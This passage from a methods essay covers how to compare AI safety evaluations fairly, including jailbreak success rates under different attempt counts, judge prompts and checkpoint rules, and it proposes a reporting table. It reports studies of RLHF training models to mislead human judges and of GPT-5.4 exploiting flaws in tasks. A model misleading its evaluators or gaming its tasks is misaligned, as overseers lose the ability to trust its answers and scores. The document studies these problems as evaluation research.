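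A second published rate for the baseline can greatly narrow the range of its possible one-shot rates. If the baseline paper also reported an any-of-5 rate of 38%, the second five attempts added only two points, so most of the prompts that ever fail must fail often. The lowest one-shot rate compatible with both figures is about 18%, which occurs if the model fails 45% of the time on two fifths of the prompts and never on the others. The treatment's 10% would then be clearly lower than the baseline's one-shot rate.

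The order of two models can change with $k$, which is a good reason to publish scores at several values of $k$. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports them at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues prove a condition under which the order can't change. If, for every threshold failure rate, model A has at least as many prompts at or above the threshold as model B, then A's any-of-k rate is at least as high as B's at every $k$.

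### Rerunning one arm

If one arm's model or attack is still available, a team can rerun it with the other arm's recipe, as Chouldechova and colleagues did when they sent each plain request 50 times. The team should first try to reproduce the published score with the published recipe, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the new software rather than the recipe.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) checked a run of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge model compares two models' answers, against the published score. GPT-4.1 mini scored 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%. But two runs can agree on the total and still differ on individual prompts. When Yorke reran the same judge on the same answers, the total moved by about one point, while the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21% of prompts. Someone who wants to know which prompts a defence fixed therefore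 needs repeated judgements, even if the overall score is stable.

### Running a grid of reasonable settings

Often several scoring methods are defensible, so researchers can score both conditions with each one and count how often the difference keeps the same sign. Social scientists call this a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2016 and 2020, and argues that AI agents now make such analyses practical at scale.

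Keeping the sign is a weaker result than keeping the whole conclusion. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) covers ten published papers and 1,755 combinations of analytical choices. One paper's result kept its sign in 72% of the combinations, but kept its sign and was statistically significant in only 9%. For each of the eight papers whose conclusion held in any combination, a single choice changed how often it held by at least 15 percentage points, so naming the most influential choice is useful.

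Yorke tested eight versions of the judge's instructions, scoring GPT-4.1 mini against a rival on a scale where 50 is a draw. GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9 with the four versions that let the judge reason before its verdict, and 49.4 to 49.9 with the four that called for the verdict alone. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative versions in advance and running each one twice, to separate the effect of the instructions from ordinary variation.

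Zhang's data show how a grid can be used to interpret a mismatched comparison. Zhang collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The table gives the gap in measured harm rates for three pairs of models. In the last column, the two models in a pair may be judged under different versions of the instructions, as can happen when their scores come from two papers.

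| Pair | Same instructions for both | Any combination of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 minus MiniMax M2 | 12.7 to 37.0 points | 9.1 to 37.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 to 15.7 points | −8.6 to 32.7 points |
| GLM-5 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.8 to 7.2 points | −14.0 to 21.8 points |

DeepSeek looks more harmful than MiniMax even when the instructions differ. It also looks more harmful than Claude under all 12 versions of the instructions when both models share the same one, but two papers that used different versions could report the opposite. Consistent results under shared instructions therefore don't show that a mismatched comparison is safe. The order of GLM-5 and Claude is unclear even under shared instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so the data don't show which instructions were the most accurate.

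An effect can be significant in every combination of settings tested and still come from the measurement, if the setting responsible was not varied. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work on a task. A scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the safety score by 7.3 points. The effect was significant in all 18 combinations of the main grid, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers.

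None of them varied the question format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions shifted scores on the safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras therefore warns that the loss may be a measurement artefact.

The scoring rule also mattered. Using a keyword search instead of the judge model to identify refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

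### Records that make repair possible

The records that survive from the original experiment determine which mismatches a later researcher can repair without new answers from the models.

| Mismatch | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The verdict on every attempt, in order |
| Mix of prompts | The verdict and category for each prompt |
| Judge, cut-off or filter | The full text of every answer |
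| Answer limit | The full text from the arm with the longer limit, to cut to the shorter one |
| Evaluation cadence or smoothing | Every raw reading, with its training step |
| Temperature | None are enough, so one arm has to run again |

For attempts, the number of successes on each prompt is enough if the attempts are independent.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting a comparison later is often infeasible unless researchers log their experiments in great detail. The logged data were insufficient for their own case study, so they ran new experiments. They used the original code but couldn't reproduce the setup exactly, because the original number format for the calculations was unstable on their machines and they had to change it.

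### A fault in the training instead of the measurement

A comparison can mislead even when it measures both arms the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The paper reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people of wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 18 on programming problems.

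For each task, people judged answers that the models from before and after the training gave to the same 250 questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. The acceptance rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. If this procedure were used to compare a model with itself (an A/A test), the expected gap would be zero, so estimator mismatch doesn't explain the result.

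Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its released code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the story task, the reward model's input didn't include the story, so it could reward persuasive answers but couldn't check them. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

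A fault of this kind leaves the measured gap between the two models intact but changes what caused it. The models may really differ in how well they mislead people, but because of missing information rather than RLHF as developers normally use it. Measuring the same models again can't resolve this, so researchers have to repeat the training. It still helps to consider in which direction the faults would shift the result. Chandna and colleagues argue that these faults should strengthen misleading behaviour, so the result can't count as a conservative estimate.

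They first ran the released code on one version of the story task and reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

Another run used the new model and prompts but withheld the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which conflicts with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the pattern was entirely due to the missing information. Changing the model or prompts was enough to remove the pattern, which suggests that the original result was fragile but doesn't isolate the cause.

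The reanalysis covers one of three experimental settings and doesn't repeat the study with human judges. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days. The release lacked the code for the supervised training that comes before RLHF, so the team had to write its own version from the original authors' descriptions. The released checkpoint chose answer B 88.5% of the time, one of the clues that led the team to inspect the code.

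In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the reanalysis, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original authors stand by their claim. They write that they withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that common training software also shortens its inputs. A reader objected that the paper had presented its setup as natural and that later papers had cited it as such. The paper describes its methods as "standard, innocuous practices" and, according to Chandna and colleagues, doesn't mention either restriction. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF, which the experiments so far don't settle.

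## Reporting standards for like-for-like comparison

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. This claim rests on two measurements, so readers need to know how the company made each one. Most published guidance tells evaluators how to describe a single measurement, and only some of it covers what must match between two measurements.

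### What existing guidance requires

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, asks evaluators to report the model version, temperature, system prompt, scoring method and a confidence interval. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends trying several kinds of prompt for each task and testing both the model and the full product with its safeguards. Neither asks evaluators to report settings separately for each condition they compare. A paper could follow both and still give a single temperature in its methods section, so readers couldn't tell whether a baseline score taken from an older paper used the same temperature.

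ISED's advice on confidence intervals should also call for an interval for the difference itself when two conditions are compared. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and the overlap between their intervals suggests there may be no real difference. That is right for 100 questions, but overlap is a poor test in general. With 830 and 870 correct answers out of 1,000, the 95% intervals still overlap slightly (80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%), yet the difference is significant even in an unpaired test ($p \approx 0.01$).

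*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and any results under alternative conditions. Under the checklist, a report that compares a model with human experts should also describe how the experts' test differed from the model's, but there is no equivalent item for comparing two models.

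*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice on comparisons. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to always score all models with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings to generate answers depends on what they want to learn. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need a prompt that suits that model.

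The rule on scoring is sound but insufficient, because a shared judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. The International Network asks evaluators to check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. Chouldechova and colleagues go further by asking researchers to report the judge's performance separately for each target system and each jailbreak method. This is the clearest request for information about each arm among the recommendations in these documents.

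The network's guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes attacks on safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which make up most of the comparisons in safety research. The guidance builds on voluntary practices that NIST, the US standards agency, published as a draft in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until the end of March.

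OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the most explicit rule for comparing systems. In what it calls a controlled comparison, all systems have the same tasks, scoring and budget, and share either one harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. If each system gets a setup optimised for it, the report should label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

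Two of OpenAI's examples show how much these choices can matter. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In the other example, the evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks. If the 13-hour estimate were compared with a rival model's corrected one, the gap would reflect the different exclusion rules as well as any difference between the models.

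METR also offers a good example of how to change a test. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and tested models again under the new setup. A shared setup can still favor some models. OpenAI suggests its own program, Codex CLI, as a common harness for coding agents, and it might suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's. The playbook also leaves open how to evaluate claims about misalignment.

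For jailbreaks, Beyer and colleagues want papers to distinguish clearly between attacks that get one attempt and attacks that get many, and to match either the budget or the success rate. They also ask for results from several common judges, with the exact judge setup or its code. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a new jailbreak scored on its best of $k$ attempts should have to beat simply repeating the request, also with $k$ attempts.

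None of these documents asks authors to list both arms' settings side by side and estimate how much each difference changes the gap.

### Reporting rules in clinical trials

McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent medicine's CONSORT statement, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Authors who follow it define each outcome in full, including how and when they assessed it. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a separate tool, RoB 2, for judging whether a trial's result is biased. Reviewers who use it consider whether the outcome could have been measured differently between the groups. Measurement is comparable when it uses the same methods and thresholds at comparable times. In an AI study, these would correspond to the judge, the cut-off and the evaluation schedule.

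RoB 2 rates a result as having a high risk of bias if the measurement probably differed between groups, whatever the likely size of the error. Medical reviewers often can't be more precise, because nobody can put the same patient through both arms of a trial at once. AI researchers can measure the same model both ways, so a standard for AI studies can also cover the size of the error.

The evidence that such checklists improve reporting is encouraging but weak. In a Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) examined 50 evaluations of CONSORT. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed the checklist on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of these differences were statistically significant. Few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals, and a journal that endorses CONSORT may attract better-reported trials anyway. More complete reporting also doesn't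 prove that the trials improved.

A before-and-after test is possible for AI. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM's criteria to three companies' reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Scoring later reports the same way would show whether reporting has changed, though not whether STREAM caused the change.

### A table with one column per arm

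The standard proposed here draws on these rules and the cases in earlier sections, and no organisation has adopted it. Researchers first write down the claim and the estimand. They then fill in a table with a column for each arm and a row for each part of the measurement. Wherever the columns differ, they explain why and measure or bound the gap that the difference would create if both arms used the same model. If they can't measure or bound the gap, they write "unknown" and narrow the claim.

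An empty cell does not mean "same as the other arm". EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which describes a public collection of evaluation records, similarly treats every absent field as a claim that nobody made. Teams should also fill in all the settings, not just the checkpoint rule, before they see any results. This is called preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice.

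Suppose a company compares a new safety training method with its old one and reports in a draft abstract that the new method cut the attack success rate from 30% to 12%, a relative reduction of 60%. The estimand is the chance that a single answer to a harmful request is harmful. The last column shows how much each difference adds to the reported 18-point reduction.

| Item | Old method | New method | Reason for the difference and effect on the gap |
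|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 public requests | Same | No difference |
| Samples per prompt | 5 | 1 | Old results come from an earlier study; changes only the error bars |
| Attempts counted | Success if any of 5 is harmful | 1 | Same reason; adds 14 points |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, no top-p limit | Same | No difference |
| System prompt and tools | Standard chat prompt, no tools | Same | No difference |
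| Judge | One model, fixed version and cut-off | Same | No difference in procedure; error rates measured in both arms and found similar |
| Exclusions | Unfinished answers count as safe (0% of answers) | Same rule (1% of answers) | New model writes longer answers; adds at most 1 point |
| Evaluation cadence | Once, after training | 10 times during training | Team wanted to monitor the new method; no effect unless it chooses among the results |
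| Checkpoint rule | Final checkpoint | Lowest score of 10 | No good reason; adds about 2 points |
| Smoothing | None | None | No difference |
| Tuning budget | 8 configurations | 8 configurations | No difference |
| Training seeds | 1 | 1 | No difference, but too few for a claim about methods |

The table shows two mismatches that inflate the result. The larger one is the number of attempts. The company still has the verdicts on all five answers to each prompt from the old study, and averaging them gives a one-shot rate of 16%, not 30%. The other mismatch is the checkpoint rule. When the team tests the new model's final checkpoint with five answers per prompt, 14% of the answers are harmful, so choosing the lowest of ten scores had lowered the new model's rate by two percentage points.

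The like-for-like comparison is therefore 16% for the old model against 14% for the new one. Suppose a paired analysis of the 400 prompts gives a 95% interval for the reduction from −1 to 5 points. The headline then changes from "the new method reduced successful attacks by 60%" to "the new model showed no clear improvement over the old one". If the company cares more about persistent attackers, it can use the same new answers to compare the any-of-5 rates, say 30% and 27%.

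Two rows limit the claim further. The unfinished answers could account for up to one of the remaining two points. The columns match in the row for training runs, but each method has only one run, so the revised headline refers to the two models rather than the two methods.

### Minimum evidence

Two kinds of evidence should accompany the table. The first is an A/A run, which tests the same model with both columns' recipes. In the example, the team could run the old model through the new recipe by sending each of the 400 prompts once, repeating this test ten times and keeping the lowest score. That score should be about 14%, two points below the model's one-shot rate of 16%. The same model scored 30% with the old recipe, so the change of recipe alone would produce a gap of about 16 points, nearly all of the 18 points in the draft abstract.

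An A/A run can also reveal differences that nobody thought to record. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a whitespace token, invisible in the finished text, could lower the success rate of the attack GCG by 28%. The table has no row for such an error, but if only one arm's software contained it, testing the same model with both programs would still show the gap. The team also needs hand-labelled answers from both arms to catch the judging errors that an A/A run misses.

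The other evidence is the sample-level output, which is every answer with its prompt, attempt number and the judge's verdict. Without the old study's individual verdicts, the company could only have calculated that the old model's one-shot rate lay between 7% and 30%. The International Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs from the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings.

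The steps in the example vary widely in cost. The table ranks them from cheapest to most expensive, assuming 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens.

| Step | Cost in the example |
|---|---|
| Fill in the table | An hour or two |
| Save the original 6,000 answers and verdicts | About 12 megabytes of storage |
| Score both arms' answers again in one batch | A few thousand calls to the judge |
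| Run the A/A test | 4,000 answers, or about $20, plus judging |
| Label 100 answers from each arm by hand | About seven hours at two minutes each |
| Add two training seeds per arm | Four more training runs |

Tuning a neglected baseline is also among the more resource-intensive steps. If the company had tried only one configuration of the old method, matching the new method's eight would take seven more training runs. The order can change for attacks that need a lot of computation. With GCG at its default settings, an A/A run on 400 prompts would take about 100 million forward passes, so the hand labels would take fewer resources.

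### Objections

Small research groups may find even this minimum too expensive. The International Network calls it an open question which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. A partial answer is to start with the cheapest steps. The first three need no new answers from the tested models, and in the example they are enough to find the 14-point mismatch. If a full A/A run is too expensive, it can use fewer prompts. With a random 50 of the 400 prompts, the estimated effect of the extra attempts would have a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to detect a 14-point gap.

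A study that makes no comparison doesn't need the table. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves to show that a failure is possible or to discover unexpected failures, without measuring how common they are. A team that publishes one working jailbreak doesn't need the table, but it would if it also claimed that the jailbreak works better than an older one.

The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. Public prompts can also end up in later models' training data. The table avoids both problems because it needs only the number of prompts, their categories and whether both arms received the same ones. The sample-level outputs are harder to share because they may contain working attacks and dangerous answers.

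ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer whose model has the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest. A team could also number its prompts and publish the verdict on every attempt at each one, without any text. Readers could then correct for unequal attempts or a different mix of prompts, but they couldn't check the judge. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in its report. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

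Closed interfaces can hide details that the team needs to report. A provider may not disclose the temperature or may change its filters without notice, and the International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The team should record any detail it can't determine as "unknown", along with the provider and test date, and can treat it like the undisclosed temperatures discussed earlier. If the provider has withdrawn the older model, the team can do the A/A run only with a substitute, whose gap may differ from the older model's.

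The table could also become a form that authors fill in without thinking. ISED cautions that overly rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming. Beyer and colleagues expect researchers to take general checklists less seriously when the items don't fit their field, so they want conferences to set mandatory guidelines for each subfield and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. Some conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to include guidelines of this kind. Authors who study finished models could mark the table's rows on cadence and smoothing as not applicable.

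The effects column is harder to fill in mechanically than a list of yes-or-no questions because it requires numbers that a reviewer can check against the saved outputs. A team can still choose convenient limits for an effect, so it should explain how it obtained them. A complete table also doesn't guarantee a good test, since two arms can match in every row even when none of the prompts asks for anything harmful. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluations.

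A more basic objection is that machine learning has progressed without such standards. Beyer and colleagues present this view alongside their own. Improvements to model designs often carry over from one dataset to another, and image generators advanced rapidly even though researchers criticised the usual metrics for disagreeing with human judgement. These examples suggest that a field can find better methods with flawed measurements, since later studies have many chances to correct a wrong result. But a company that releases a model because of a spurious 18-point improvement may not discover the mistake until people are already using the model.
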